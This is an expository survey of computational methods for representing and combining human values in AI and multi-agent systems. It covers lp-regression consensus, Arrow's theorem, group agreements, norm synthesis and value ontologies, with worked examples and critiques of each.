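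With that safeguard, an agent can act on a partial order. The economist Amartya Sen's account of maximisation requires only that the chosen option be no worse than any other available one. If the agent cannot rank two holiday destinations, it can pick either. When more is at stake, it could report that it cannot rank the options and ask a person. Chang has similarly proposed designing AI to recognise when options are on a par and bring in a person to choose. The Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model* contrasts her proposal with the usual assumption that one option must be better than, worse than or equal to another.

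Wang doubts that asking a person is enough in many settings. A car can't consult its passenger at every time step, and a program that gives every option a single score can't detect when it should ask. But people can sometimes answer in advance. Wang describes a study of liver transplants that simulated hundreds of possible allocation policies and discarded those that did worse without any compensating advantage. The remaining policies involved trade-offs, such as between total deaths and regional differences in access, and the researchers left the choice to policymakers. Once policymakers adopt a policy, a program can rank patients as soon as an organ arrives.

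The clinic's program could prompt the clinic manager to choose between the two schedules and store her choice as a decision about that kind of week. A general weight would go beyond what she said. Osman and d'Inverno's taxonomy would need an extra field to record that she could not weigh continuity against fairness, because their algorithm may fill in anything she leaves blank.

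## Combining many stakeholders' values into one system or several

Osman and d'Inverno leave it to other methods to combine the taxonomies of a community's members. A clinic with several managers needs such a method because its scheduler can follow only one set of scores and weights at a time. The managers may differ in how they ground values as well as in how much importance they give them, so the method has to combine both, or its designers have to explain why one is already settled.

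### A consensus at the smallest distance

Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Pluralistic Value Alignment*, proposed lp-regression, apparently the first method for combining whole value systems. Each person has one table of judgements, which records how far each action promotes or demotes each value, and another table that records how strongly they prefer each value to every other. The method combines the judgements first and the preferences second. In each step it looks for the consensus numbers s that minimise

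[Σ wᵢ |rᵢ − s|ᵖ]^(1/p)

where rᵢ is person i's number for an entry in the table, wᵢ is that person's influence, and the sum runs over all people and all entries. Whoever runs the method chooses p, which can be any number from 1 upwards.

*Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* (Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect of p with four friends choosing between a private car and car sharing. Each friend rates both options from 1 to 7 on power, tradition and safety. Their ratings for the private car's safety are 7, 3, 3 and 1.

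| | Consensus rating | Sum of the four differences | Sum of their squares | Largest difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 1 (median) | 3 | 6 | 20 | 4 |
| p = 2 (mean) | 3.5 | 7 | 19 | 3.5 |
| p = ∞ (midpoint of the extremes) | 4 | 8 | 20 | 3 |

Lera-Leri and colleagues call p = 1 utilitarian because it minimises the group's total disagreement with the consensus. They call p = ∞ egalitarian because it minimises the largest disagreement, in the spirit of Rawls's concern for the worst-off member of society. As p increases from 1 to ∞, the consensus moves gradually from the majority towards the outliers.

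The method was tried on survey data from 34 European countries to illustrate how it works, not to draw conclusions about Europe. A country's preference for "religiosity" over "permissiveness" was the share of its respondents who called religion important. Its judgements on divorce and parenting by same-sex couples were the average opinions of religious and non-religious respondents, on a scale from −1 to 1.

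| | p = 1, countries count equally | p = 1, countries count by population | p = ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference for religiosity | 0.504 | 0.444 | 0.580 |
| Religiosity's judgement of same-sex parenting | −0.288 | 0.007 | −0.158 |
| Religiosity's judgement of divorce | 0.013 | 0.123 | 0.029 |

With p = 1, which value comes first depends on whether each country counts equally or in proportion to its population. Population makes no difference with p = ∞, because the formula no longer includes the influence weights. The figure of 0.580 is halfway between Georgia (0.94) and Czechia (0.22), and it would stay the same wherever the other 32 countries fell between those two.

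The friends' example shows a worse consequence. For every combination of vehicle and value, one friend's rating is 7 and another's is 1, so the egalitarian consensus is always 4. The friends therefore cannot use it to choose between the private car and car sharing, although three of the four prefer car sharing by their own ratings and weights. The mean ratings favour car sharing on tradition and safety and are tied on power.

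Whether the name "utilitarian" fits also depends on what people are assumed to care about. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) treats each stakeholder's satisfaction as a weighted sum of an outcome's scores. Under that assumption, using the mean of the stakeholders' weights leads to the outcome with the highest total satisfaction, but using the median may not. Suppose three clinic managers give fairness weights of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.4, with the rest going to continuity. They have to choose between a schedule that scores 1 for fairness and 0 for continuity and another that scores the reverse. Their total satisfaction is 1.7 with the first schedule and 1.3 with the second. Using the mean fairness weight of about 0.57 leads to the first schedule, but using the median of 0.4 leads to the second.

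Using the median here favors the majority and reduces total satisfaction. It is utilitarian only if managers' dissatisfaction depends on how far the clinic's official weights are from their own. Most managers would probably care more about the schedule.

Choosing p once may not be enough either. In the European data weighted by population, p = 2.5 gives judgements closer to the egalitarian result but preferences closer to the utilitarian one. Lera-Leri and colleagues therefore recommend checking the two separately. Two agents that start from the same survey and both report using p = 2.5 would at least get the same answer, but "egalitarian" would describe only the judgements.

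### Exaggeration

People who know how the method works may misreport their ratings to change the result. Suppose the second friend rates the private car's safety at 3 and wants the group's mean to be 3 too. If everyone is honest, the mean is 3.5. If he reports 1 instead, it becomes (7 + 1 + 3 + 1) / 4 = 3. But if the third friend, who also wants a mean of 3, reports 1 as well, the mean falls to 2.5.

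Using the median removes this temptation. Someone whose true rating is above the median cannot raise the median by reporting a higher number, and reporting a number below it can only move the median further from their true rating. This holds as long as the method always picks the same one, such as the lower, when an even-sized group has two different middle ratings.

The egalitarian setting is meant to protect minorities, but it is the easiest to manipulate because people can pull the result toward their own view by pretending to be in an extreme minority. If the ratings were 7, 3, 3 and 3, the midpoint between the highest and lowest would be 5, and any one of the three who agree could lower it to 4 by reporting 1. This would work just as well in a group of a thousand, where each person's rating counts for only a thousandth of the mean.

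Even with the median, people have a reason to rate honestly only if they care about the rating itself. The second friend may care more about the trip, and he prefers car sharing. If he reports 1 for the private car's safety, the ratings become 7, 1, 3 and 1, and a method that takes the lower middle number gives the car a 1 instead of a 3. Participants in a public consultation usually also care about the decision that follows.

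### Arrow's theorem and comparable numbers

Combining rankings raises a more basic problem, which the economist Kenneth Arrow identified in 1951. Suppose one manager ranks fairness first, continuity second and cost third. A second manager ranks them continuity, cost, fairness, and a third ranks them cost, fairness, continuity. Two of the three managers rank fairness above continuity, two rank continuity above cost, and two rank cost above fairness. Majority voting on pairs of values therefore produces a cycle.

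Arrow proved that no other rule escapes all such trouble. With at least three options and at least two people, no rule for turning individual rankings into a group ranking can meet all of these conditions:

- It works for every possible combination of individual rankings and always gives a complete, consistent group ranking.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's order of two options depends only on how the members order those two.
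- No single member's ranking always prevails.

The theorem applies to rankings. If the managers instead give numbers that mean the same thing for each of them, the clinic can average the numbers and satisfy the counterparts of all four conditions. Amartya Sen showed that the impossibility remains if each person's numbers are on a private scale, because nobody can then tell whether one manager's 0.6 is more than another's 0.4. Abia, Serramia and Alonso (2025), in *Finding our common moral values*, recommend Sen's work on comparable numbers as a resource for combining value systems.

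Projects usually make weights comparable by scaling each person's weights to add up to one. This is a reasonable way to give everyone an equal say, but it can bring back a version of the problem. In this example, two managers weigh three values.

| | Fairness | Continuity | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| First manager | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Second manager | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| Mean | 0.30 | 0.325 | 0.375 |

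Continuity comes out slightly ahead of fairness. If the clinic then removes cost from the list because head office has taken over the budget, and rescales the remaining weights to add up to one, the first manager's weights become 0.67 for fairness and 0.33 for continuity, and the second's become 0.42 and 0.58. The means are 0.54 for fairness and 0.46 for continuity. Fairness now ranks first, although neither manager has changed their mind about the two values. Two organisations with the same members could therefore disagree about the group's priorities just because one has a longer list of values.

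A later version of lp-regression is closer to Arrow's original setting. *Aggregating value systems for decision support* (Lera-Leri, Liscio and colleagues, 2024) applies it to Dutch citizens' rankings of five values by treating each position in a ranking as a number. The gap between first and second place then counts as much as the gap between fourth and fifth, for everybody. Taking the mean position is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting rule that violates Arrow's third condition.

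### When averaging meanings makes no sense

Combining a group's values doesn't help if its members mean different things by the same value. Abia and colleagues imagine two people who both put security first, but one thinks it requires widespread gun ownership and the other thinks it requires strict gun control. Averaging their views gives a consensus in which security still comes first but has a meaning that neither of them holds.

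The European data contain a milder case, in which the "permissiveness" judgement of same-sex parenting is the average opinion of people who do not consider religion important. In Azerbaijan that average is −0.85, slightly lower than the −0.83 for "religiosity". Averaging the countries' "permissiveness" judgements therefore combines opposite opinions under one label.

Abia and colleagues offer guidelines for such problems, organised around four choices. The first is whether to combine people's own judgements of what each value requires, or to fix one set of judgements for everyone and combine only the importance people give each value. They recommend using personal judgements when these differ a little and common ones when they are opposed. That is sensible for computing, but in the gun example somebody would first have to decide what security means, which is what the two people disagree about.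 It seems better to use one of their alternatives, which are to leave out any value whose meanings are too far apart or to split it into two, such as public security and private security.

They suggest p = 1 for a population with fairly similar opinions and p = ∞ when a minority needs more weight. For example, few residents need ramps instead of stairs, so a proposal for ramps may never win an ordinary vote. Values in between could make up for uneven turnout, such as high-income residents taking part more often, but the right value would be hard to find.

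But a higher p gives people more weight based only on how unusual their opinions are, so it can help someone who wants to sabotage the consultation as much as a wheelchair user. Who counts as worst off also depends on how distance is measured. In lp-regression with p = ∞, it is the person with the largest gap on any single entry. Abia and colleagues first measure each person's distance from the consensus over the whole value system, so someone who disagrees moderately about everything could count as worst off.

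The third choice is whether to use a general method or one made for a particular decision. Their example of the second kind is minimal decision divergence, which looks for a consensus whose ranking of the available actions is as close as possible to the members' own rankings. This would have helped the friends, since the consensus of all 4s is exactly halfway between the extremes and doesn't indicate how to travel. The method needs a fairly short list of actions, and nobody had implemented it when they wrote.

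Finally, people can discuss their values instead of having a program combine them. Discussion can uncover arguments that nobody had considered and lead to compromises that people accept voluntarily. It is also slow, and the result depends on who takes part and who dominates the conversation. The same citizens might reach a different conclusion a week later, whereas lp-regression gives the same result each time it is run with the same settings.

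### One agreement per group

Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues form groups and find a separate agreement for each, rather than forcing everybody into one consensus. A value system consists of a matrix that rates every option on every value, and a set of weights that add up to one. Each agent also has two confidence bounds, which are supposed to limit how far it will move from its own matrix and weights.

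Initially, two agents are linked if the distance between their matrices and weights is less than the smaller of their two bounds. At each step, each agent moves its numbers slightly towards those of its neighbours and slightly back towards its own original numbers. The program then cuts links between agents that are now too far apart and links those that have come close enough. The pull towards the original numbers fades over time, so linked agents end up with the same numbers, and each connected cluster becomes a group with its own agreement.

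Within a group, the agreement maximises the members' total utility. If x is the group's rating for an entry, xᵢ is a member's own rating and ωᵢ is the weight that member gives the value, the member's utility for the entry is

−[(x − xᵢ) / (1 − ωᵢ)]²

The best x is a weighted mean in which each member has a pull of 1 / (1 − ωᵢ)². The friends give safety weights of 0.2, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.4, so their pulls are about 1.56, 6.25, 2.04 and 2.78. If all four are in one group, the private car's safety rating is

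(7 × 1.56 + 3 × 6.25 + 3 × 2.04 + 1 × 2.78) / 12.63 ≈ 3.05

This is lower than the plain mean of 3.5, mainly because the second friend cares most about safety and rates the car at 3.

Giving more say to people who care more about a value makes sense, but the formula gives them far more. If the first friend claimed a weight of 0.8 for safety instead of 0.2, his pull would rise from 1.56 to 25 and the group's rating from 3.05 to about 5.62. He would lose some influence over the ratings for power and tradition, since his weights must add up to one, but that matters little to someone who wants to win on one issue.

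The confidence bounds also don't guarantee that the agreement stays close to each member's original numbers, because the program only compares neighbours' current numbers with each other. Suppose four people rate an option 1, 3, 5 and 7, give the value equal weight, and each have a bound of 2.5. Each is linked to the next, so all four converge on 4, and the first and last move by 3, which is more than their bound. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues define an acceptable agreement as one within every member's bounds, so the program would need a final check against the original numbers.

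They also say that the bounds implement minimal decision divergence, but small changes to a matrix can still reverse a close decision. No central server collects everybody's values, but an agent's first message to a neighbour contains its original numbers. Every agent in the experiments could reach every other one, so the experiments did not really test whether the method protects privacy.

### Dutch citizens and European countries

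The team tried the method on two datasets. The first covers 876 participants in a 2020 consultation on energy policy in Súdwest-Fryslân, a Dutch municipality. The participants considered six options, and Siebert and colleagues had already estimated each participant's value system. The second covers 36 countries in the European Values Study, coded in much the same way as in the earlier study of 34 countries. The team derived the confidence bounds from the distances between participants' value systems and used the same bounds for every participant in a run.

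| Confidence bounds | Groups of Dutch participants | Groups of countries |
|---|---|---|
| First quartile of the distances | 45 | 11 |
| Median | 8 | 2 |
| Third quartile | 3 | 1 |
| Largest distance | 1 | Not run, since one group had already formed |

Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues report that their method substantially improves individual utilities over lp-regression. But their method maximises this same utility, which measures how close an agreement is to each person's original numbers. Splitting a group can never lower the best possible total utility, because each part could keep the old agreement. If all 876 participants were in groups of one, each would have a perfect score without having agreed with anyone. The run with 45 groups was partly like this, with one large group and many participants on their own. A fairer comparison would run lp-regression inside the same groups, or compare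 the method with ordinary clustering into the same number of groups.

The team prefers the version with eight groups. Two of these groups rank becoming an energy supplier for the rest of the Netherlands first, with no ties, and another ranks it last, so a single consensus would have hidden some disagreement. But the eight rankings don't include the groups' sizes, which makes the supplier option look more popular than it was. In the consultation, each participant had 100 points to distribute among six options, and the supplier option received the lowest average, 4.71. Lera-Leri and colleagues report an average of 29.05 for the most popular option, in which the municipality takes the lead. A council that treated the eight groups as equal in size would get a badly distorted picture of its residents' preferences.

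No one asked the participants how far they were willing to move. The researchers set the bounds, so they partly decided the number of groups.

The European results appear to contain an error. With the median bounds, one group consists mainly of Eastern European countries, plus Italy and Portugal, and leans towards religiosity, while the other is mostly Western European and leans towards permissiveness. According to the paper, the religious group judges both divorce and same-sex parenting more favourably than the permissive group does. The country data in the 2022 study suggest the opposite. Religious respondents in Georgia, the most religious country, score −0.71 on same-sex parenting and −0.50 on divorce, while those in Denmark score 0.25 on same-sex parenting and 0.53 on divorce.

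This can be checked with the 2022 data. The table shows the results of applying the method's own weighting to the 17 countries where most respondents call religion important and to the 17 where most do not.

| | Parenting, religious respondents | Parenting, non-religious | Divorce, religious | Divorce, non-religious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published for the religious group | 0.11 | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.54 |
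| Published for the permissive group | −0.62 | −0.38 | −0.37 | 0.15 |
| Calculated for the 17 mainly religious countries | −0.61 | −0.36 | −0.36 | 0.14 |
| Calculated for the other 17 countries | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.53 |

Swapping the two published labels makes the numbers match almost exactly, and the small remaining differences probably come from the slightly different set of countries. The grouping seems sound, but an agent that loaded the matrices under their published labels would attribute each group's opinions to the other.

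The calculated pulls can also be uneven. Georgia's weight of 0.94 for religiosity gives it a pull of 278 on that value, compared with about 4 for Russia, whose weight is 0.51. Among the 17 mainly religious countries, Georgia has 49% of the total pull on what religiosity means.

### Leaving the disagreement in place

Work on language models offers ways to avoid a group value system. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) surveys research on how models should represent human disagreement rather than average it away. It distinguishes between Overton pluralism, which presents the range of views people hold on a question, steerable pluralism, which answers from a specified perspective, and distributional pluralism, which gives each answer as often as people in a chosen population would. If a user asks whether a city should have more car-free streets, a model could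 set out several positions, argue from the needs of people with limited mobility, or, if half of the residents favour more car-free streets, favour them in half of its answers.

A model can match the overall proportions and still misrepresent every group. In an example from Wu and Bodhwani, two equally large groups choose an option with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. A model that swaps the two probabilities still gets the overall figure of 0.5 right. Anyone who checks a system against a whole population should therefore also check it against the groups in that population, as far as the number of respondents allows.

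These approaches suit questions where a user wants information or advice, but they do not settle who gets the clinic's ten appointments. Even if the scheduler described the hospital's and the charity's views perfectly, it would still have to choose which patients to book. Choosing the hospital's schedule with a probability of one half would be a kind of distributional pluralism and might be fair over many weeks, but the clinic would first need to agree to the lottery.

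*A Theory of Appropriateness with Applications to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) questions whether people need common values at all. In its account, people get along largely by following the conventions and norms of each setting, which others enforce by approval and disapproval. An agent would then need to learn what is appropriate in a given place and role, but would not need a ranking of everybody's values to do so. For example, the hospital and the charity might use the hospital's rule in odd weeks and the charity's in even weeks, without ever agreeing on what fairness is.

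That is how many organisations work, and it requires much less of a taxonomy. The weakness is that a convention can last because powerful people enforce it. If the hospital owns the building and its rule applies every week, the arrangement may be stable and everyone may know what is appropriate, while patients in the south keep waiting. To object, the charity needs to say what is wrong with the rule, and it will probably appeal to fairness.

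### When the groups have to act together

Having several agreements works well when each group can act on its own. Two uHelp communities can use different rules for the same app without ever interacting. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues suggest that the municipality could adopt different energy policies in areas where one group has a large majority. That may be possible for rooftop panels, but the municipality has to make a single decision about whether to become a national energy supplier.

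They give no rule for such cases, and the obvious rules raise the original problem again. Suppose the four friends form three groups, whose agreements on the private car's safety are 7, 3 and 1, and the middle group has two people. Counting each person equally gives (7 + 3 + 3 + 1) / 4 = 3.5, the same mean they would have got without forming groups. Counting each group equally gives 11 / 3 ≈ 3.67 and lets someone gain influence by refusing to join anybody. The groups could also bargain, but then the result depends on what each can do if the talks fail, and at the clinic the hospital can presumably hold out longer.

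A council can still use the groups as a description, to see which opinions a single average would hide and who will object to a decision. For a decision that binds everyone, though, a single consensus with published settings seems better than several agreements and an unstated way of choosing between them, because people can see and dispute the value of p, the influence weights and the list of participants. An agent that receives another organisation's consensus needs the same information, since it cannot tell from the numbers alone whose opinions they combine or how.

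Someone has to choose those settings. LaCroix (2026) argues in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* that this makes alignment a matter of governance as well as engineering. He asks whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and what is given up to achieve it. A system can meet its objective and be fully transparent, yet serve one group while harming another. In his example of predictive policing, the communities most affected have the least access to ways of correcting the system. No choice of p gives them that access, and he therefore wants institutions in which affected people can contest and change decisions.

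Participants are chosen even earlier. In the Dutch consultation, policymakers and a panel of 45 citizens wrote the six options before anyone else took part. Abia and colleagues report that the Paris participatory budget, in which residents vote on how to spend public money, had 137,622 participants in 2023, about 6.5% of the population. They suggest correcting for low turnout with a value system that represents the whole population, and cite a study in which the corrected budget largely satisfied both participants and non-participants. Someone still has to collect the non-participants' values, because Lp-regression can give outliers more influence but cannot include people who are missing from the data.

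## Agent frameworks that reason with values, and ontologies that connect them

In multi-agent research, applying an agreed value system often means choosing norms, because whoever runs a system may not have built the agents in it. The hospital cannot rewrite the charity's scheduling program, but the two organisations can agree on rules that both programs have to follow. Montes and Sierra (2022), in *Synthesis and Properties of Optimally Value-Aligned Normative Systems*, choose such rules by simulating a society and judging the state it ends up in. Serramia, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues (2023), in *Encoding Ethics to Compute Value-Aligned Norms*, judge each norm by the action it requires, permits or forbids, without running a simulation.

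### Judging norms by the society they produce

For each value v, the designer writes a function f that scores every possible state of the society from −1 (strongly opposes the value) to 1 (strongly promotes it). The alignment of a set of norms N with v is the expected score of the final state:

alignment(N, v) = E[f(final state under N)]

A program estimates this by running the simulation many times and averaging the scores. It then searches for the norms with the highest average.

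In Montes and Sierra's example, 200 agents start with random wealth between 0 and 100, and ten of them always try to evade tax. At every step, the model sorts the agents by wealth into five groups of 40. Each group pays tax into a common fund, which grows by 5% and is then shared out among the groups. The norms have twelve adjustable numbers: a tax rate and a share of the fund for each group, the chance of catching an evader (at most 50%) and the size of the fine.

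The example has two values. Equality is 1 − 2G, where G is the Gini index (0 for perfect equality, 1 for perfect inequality). Fairness is 2s − 1, where s is the share of evaders who end up in the poorest group. The search tested each set of norms on 500 runs of ten steps.

| What the search maximised | Equality | Fairness | Chance of catching an evader | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (starting state) | 0.34 | −0.59 | 0% | 0% |
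| Equality | 0.95 | −0.28 | 44% | 61% |
| Fairness | 0.60 | 0.93 | 45% | 56% |
| Equality × fairness | 0.71 | 0.88 | 31% | 77% |
| The lower of the two scores | 0.74 | 0.74 | 45% | 85% |

The norms for equality and the norms for fairness treat evaders almost identically, yet fairness is −0.28 under the norms for equality and 0.93 under the norms for fairness. The difference comes from the taxes. Under the norms for fairness, the two richest groups pay taxes of 72% and 66% at every step, because uncaught evaders accumulate in those groups, and the three middle groups receive 89% of the fund. Many honest agents become poor as a result, but this doesn't lower the fairness score, which depends only on where the evaders end up.

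Montes and Sierra use the Shapley value from game theory to find out which norms matter. They introduce the norms one at a time, in every possible order, and average the change each norm makes. The order matters because a fine does nothing until somebody catches evaders. Under the norms for equality, the tax rates account for 0.50 of the 0.61 total improvement, and the fine for 0.01. Under the norms for fairness, the fine accounts for 0.42 of the 1.52 total improvement.

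The simulated evaders never react to any of this. They evade as often with a fine of 85% as with no fine, so the model leaves out deterrence, presumably the main reason to have a fine. Montes and Sierra kept the agents this simple to focus on the search, and they expect the best norms to depend on how the agents reason. The same method would accommodate more realistic agents, but the recommended norms would then be only as good as the model of how people behave.

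*Multi-Value Alignment in Normative Multi-Agent System* (2023) extends this kind of search to several values at once, including incompatible ones, and to groups of agents with different values. Osman describes an application closer to real policy, in which experts sorted policies by whether they discriminate against poor people. In a simulation, the discriminatory policies led to more inequality.

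### Judging norms by the actions they regulate

Serramia and colleagues describe a value by two numbers for every action, both between −1 and 1. One number, p, is how praiseworthy it is to perform the action, and the other, q, is how praiseworthy it is not to. The two cannot both be positive or both be negative. A norm then promotes the value to this degree:

- obligation: (p − q) / 2
- permission: k(p − q) / 2
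- prohibition: −(p − q) / 2

The decision maker chooses a number k, between 0 and 1, that sets how much a permission counts compared with an obligation. To score a set of norms, the program multiplies each norm's promotion of each value by that value's importance and adds the results. It picks the highest-scoring set in which no two norms are incompatible and no norm makes another redundant. Off-the-shelf optimisation software can find this set, using one yes-or-no variable for each norm.

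In the running example, agents come across garbage on their way somewhere. Civility has an importance of 2, timeliness has an importance of 1, and k is 1.

| Candidate norm | Civility | Timeliness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents must clean up garbage in their way | 0.4 | −0.5 | 0.3 |
| Agents must clean up all the garbage they see | 0.5 | −1 | 0 |
| Agents may kick garbage out of their way | −1 | 1 | −1 |

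The three norms exclude one another, so the program selects the first. The same formula would give a ban on kicking garbage a score of 2 × 1 − 1 = 1, higher than any candidate's, but nobody had put that ban on the list. The method can find the best norms only among those the decision maker has thought of.

Serramia and colleagues also apply the method to the European Values Study. The candidate norms permit or prohibit divorce and adoption by same-sex couples. The values are religiosity and permissiveness, as in Lera-Leri and colleagues' study, and their importance and judgements come from religious and non-religious respondents.

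| | Permitting adoption | Permitting divorce | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 0.56 | 0.70 | Permit both |
| Czech Republic | 0.07 | 0.25 | Permit both |
| Albania | −0.62 | −0.29 | Prohibit both |

These scores are less informative about values than they look. Sweden's score for adoption is 0.31 × 0.44 + 0.69 × 0.61 = 0.56, where 0.31 and 0.69 are the two groups' shares of the respondents and 0.44 and 0.61 are their average opinions. This is just the average opinion of all respondents, so the recommendation would have been the same if Serramia and colleagues had split the Swedes by age instead of religion and called the two values "youth" and "experience". The values would matter if their importance did not come from group size.

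The Albanian result also shows how much turning a survey question into a norm can distort respondents' views. The survey asked whether divorce can be justified, and many people may think it seldom is but not want it banned. The candidate norm also applies only to justified divorces, so the program recommends forbidding even those. Serramia and colleagues offer the example as an illustration, not as a policy proposal.

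### The same fine under both methods

Montes and Sierra call the method of Serramia's group deontological, meaning that it judges acts in themselves rather than by their results. The group itself calls the method "inherently utilitarian". Each method's arithmetic is more useful than either label for predicting when the two methods will disagree.

If people think it is completely fair for a caught tax evader to pay a fine (p = 1) and completely unfair not to pay it (q = −1), then under Serramia and colleagues' formula, the rule requiring the fine promotes fairness to the maximum degree of 1. The rule's score is the same whatever the other norms are, because the score of a set is the sum of its norms' scores. In the tax simulation, two tax systems with similar fines and similar chances of being caught had fairness scores of −0.28 and 0.93. That difference comes from how the norms work together,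 so a method that scores norms one by one cannot capture it.

The simulation also leaves out the view, which many people would hold, that evaders ought to pay a fine whether or not it makes them poor. Montes and Sierra's fairness function has no term for this. A designer could add one, but would then be judging part of the norm directly.

Judging norms by their results seems better when a credible model of people's behaviour exists, because it can reveal unintended side effects. The clinic might consider it fair to require two days' notice from everyone, then learn from a simulation that most of the cancelled appointments belong to patients who work irregular shifts. Without such a model, judging norms directly is more honest than inventing a simulation. An agent that receives the statement "this norm promotes fairness to degree 0.8" also needs to know which method produced the number.

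It also needs the date. *Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium* (Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues, 2026) describes a system as in equilibrium when its members' values and its norms align. Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues point out that the equilibrium does not last, because members join and leave and their values change. Both methods calculate the best norms for one moment, so somebody has to decide when to repeat the calculation.

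### Values in an agent's choice of plan

Norms usually leave an agent several permitted actions. In the belief-desire-intention model, the agent may have more than one plan for the same goal and has to pick one. Cranefield, Winikoff and colleagues (2017), in *No Pizza for You*, use values to make that choice. They argue that an agent should know how its user prioritizes values to give adequate support, and should be able to explain its decisions in terms of values.

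According to Serramia and colleagues, the agent in this model picks the plan that minimises the sum of the current importance of all values. The word "current" suggests that importance changes over time, whereas most of the models so far use fixed weights. A made-up example shows how such a rule could work if a value becomes less important once the agent has served it.

Suppose a care agent is choosing dinner for an older man, and health has a current importance of 6 and enjoyment 4. The agent picks the meal that leaves the lower total importance. Salad would lower the importance of health by 3, leaving 3 + 4 = 7. Pizza would lower the importance of enjoyment by 3 and raise that of health by 1, leaving 7 + 1 = 8, so the agent chooses salad. After a week of salads, the importance of health has fallen to 1 and that of enjoyment has risen to 7. Salad can now lower the importance of health only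 to 0, leaving 0 + 7 = 7, while pizza would leave 2 + 4 = 6. The agent now chooses pizza, although the man's general priorities have not changed.

An agent with fixed weights that always scored the two meals the same way would serve salad every evening. Importance that changes over time is harder to share, though. If a second care agent copied the numbers on the first evening and used them a week later, it would choose the wrong meal, even with the same values and the same rule for choosing between plans.

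### What an ontology adds

These programs represent values in different forms. Montes and Sierra's program has a function that scores states, Serramia and colleagues' program has two numbers for each action, and the care agent has importance weights that change from day to day. An ontology could describe all of them with one set of classes and relations, so that another program could at least identify what kind of number it has received.

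Most ontologies in this field use the Web Ontology Language (OWL), a web standard. A developer writes facts in three parts, such as (two-day rule, promotes, fairness), and general statements, such as "every obligation is a norm". Software called a reasoner draws conclusions from them. If one organisation's file lists the two-day rule as an obligation, another organisation's program can search for norms and find it, even though the entry doesn't contain the word "norm".

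An ontology can also help an agent act. *The Belief-Desire-Intention Ontology for modelling mental reality and agency* (Zuppiroli, Longo and colleagues, 2025) describes an extension of an agent programming language in which plans apply to whole classes of events. If the ontology lists a cancellation as a kind of appointment change, a scheduling agent could use its general plan for changes when a patient cancels. The agent could also check whether a new belief is consistent with the ontology before storing it.

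### ValueNet

ValueNet is a modular ontology of values. *Basic Human Values and Moral Foundations Theory in ValueNet Ontology* (De Giorgis, Gangemi and Damiano, 2022) presents one module for Schwartz's theory and another for moral foundations theory, which was developed by the psychologists Graham and Haidt. Moral foundations theory treats six values as innate and universal: care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty (De Giorgis and Gangemi, 2023). The module for this theory, by De Giorgis and Damiano, pairs values with their violations, such as care with harm. De Giorgis's *Moral and Cultural Values* adds a theory by Curry and represents each value as a frame, a structured description of a type of situation.

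Keeping the theories in separate modules avoids having to choose between them, but it doesn't provide a way to translate one into another. Fairness, for example, is one of the six moral foundations but not one of Schwartz's ten values. The nearest item in his survey is equality, which falls under universalism along with the protection of nature. A program that converts data from one theory to the other needs a rule that someone has to write and defend.

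ValueNet is designed to find moral content in speech and writing. This requires a program to recognise that a complaint about queue-jumping concerns fairness, but not to calculate how fair a queue is. The clinic could use ValueNet to detect that the hospital's and the charity's staff are both talking about fairness, but it would need another model to score the fairness of giving eight appointments to the north and two to the south.

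### The value awareness engineering ontology

Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2024), in *An Ontology for Value Awareness Engineering*, wanted a vocabulary that describes both values and the software that acts on them. They began with seven questions the ontology should be able to answer. One is which properties of an outcome or norm relate to a given value, and in which context. Another is what statements an agent can make about how well outcomes or norms match values.

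The core of the ontology has 129 classes and 1,575 axioms (statements that define classes and relations). Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues attribute most of the axioms to classes they imported from DOLCE+DnS Ultralite, a general-purpose ontology covering things such as agents, events and situations. They took Schwartz's values from ValueNet and parts of their description of norms from ODRL, a web standard for stating how people may use digital content. The ontology's size is therefore a poor measure of how much theory of values it contains.

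They tested it by encoding three existing theories, each as a separate ontology built on the core. The third case uses an earlier version of Serramia's method, from *Moral Values in Norm Decision Making* (Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues, 2018).

| Theory | Concepts encoded | Axioms used | Axioms per concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montes and Sierra | 8 | 800 | 100 |
| Osman and d'Inverno's value taxonomies | 14 | 734 | 52 |
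| Serramia and colleagues (2018) | 27 | 671 | 25 |

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues take the falling numbers in the last column as a sign of growing conciseness. The comparison is not quite fair, because most of the axioms in the first case describe details of the tax example and several concepts in the third case overlap. The more convincing result is that a reasoner found no contradiction in any of the ontologies, although the theories disagree about whether a norm's value depends on its consequences.

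One reason is that the ontology can store a claim about values as an agent's statement in a particular context. Osman and d'Inverno's taxonomies, for instance, become statements by their holders. The hospital's statement that fairness means waiting time and the charity's statement that it means equal numbers can then be stored in one file, and both are true as records of what each organisation holds.

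The ontology's limits are more serious for anyone who wants to run an agent on it. OWL and the rule language that Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues added to it could not always combine numbers. The researchers calculated alignment scores for Osman and d'Inverno's examples, but they say the languages cannot do this in every case. They say the same of averaging a parent's importance and estimating Montes and Sierra's alignment from many simulated runs. They also could not express monotonicity or idempotence, the conditions that keep a parent's importance within the range of its children's.

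An agent would have to do these calculations in ordinary code outside the ontology, and two agents may use different code. For instance, Osman and d'Inverno's two ways of averaging importance give different results for the same community. The ontology has a class for this calculation, but two programs could both file their differing results under it without a reasoner finding an inconsistency.

Another limit is that an OWL reasoner treats anything unstated as unknown, not as false. This makes sense on the web, where no file is ever complete, but it means that the reasoner cannot conclude that a set of norms is free of conflicts, because there might be one that nobody has recorded. Serramia and colleagues' method requires that conclusion before it can accept a set of norms. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suggest adding SHACL, a language for checking data on the assumption that the file is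 complete.

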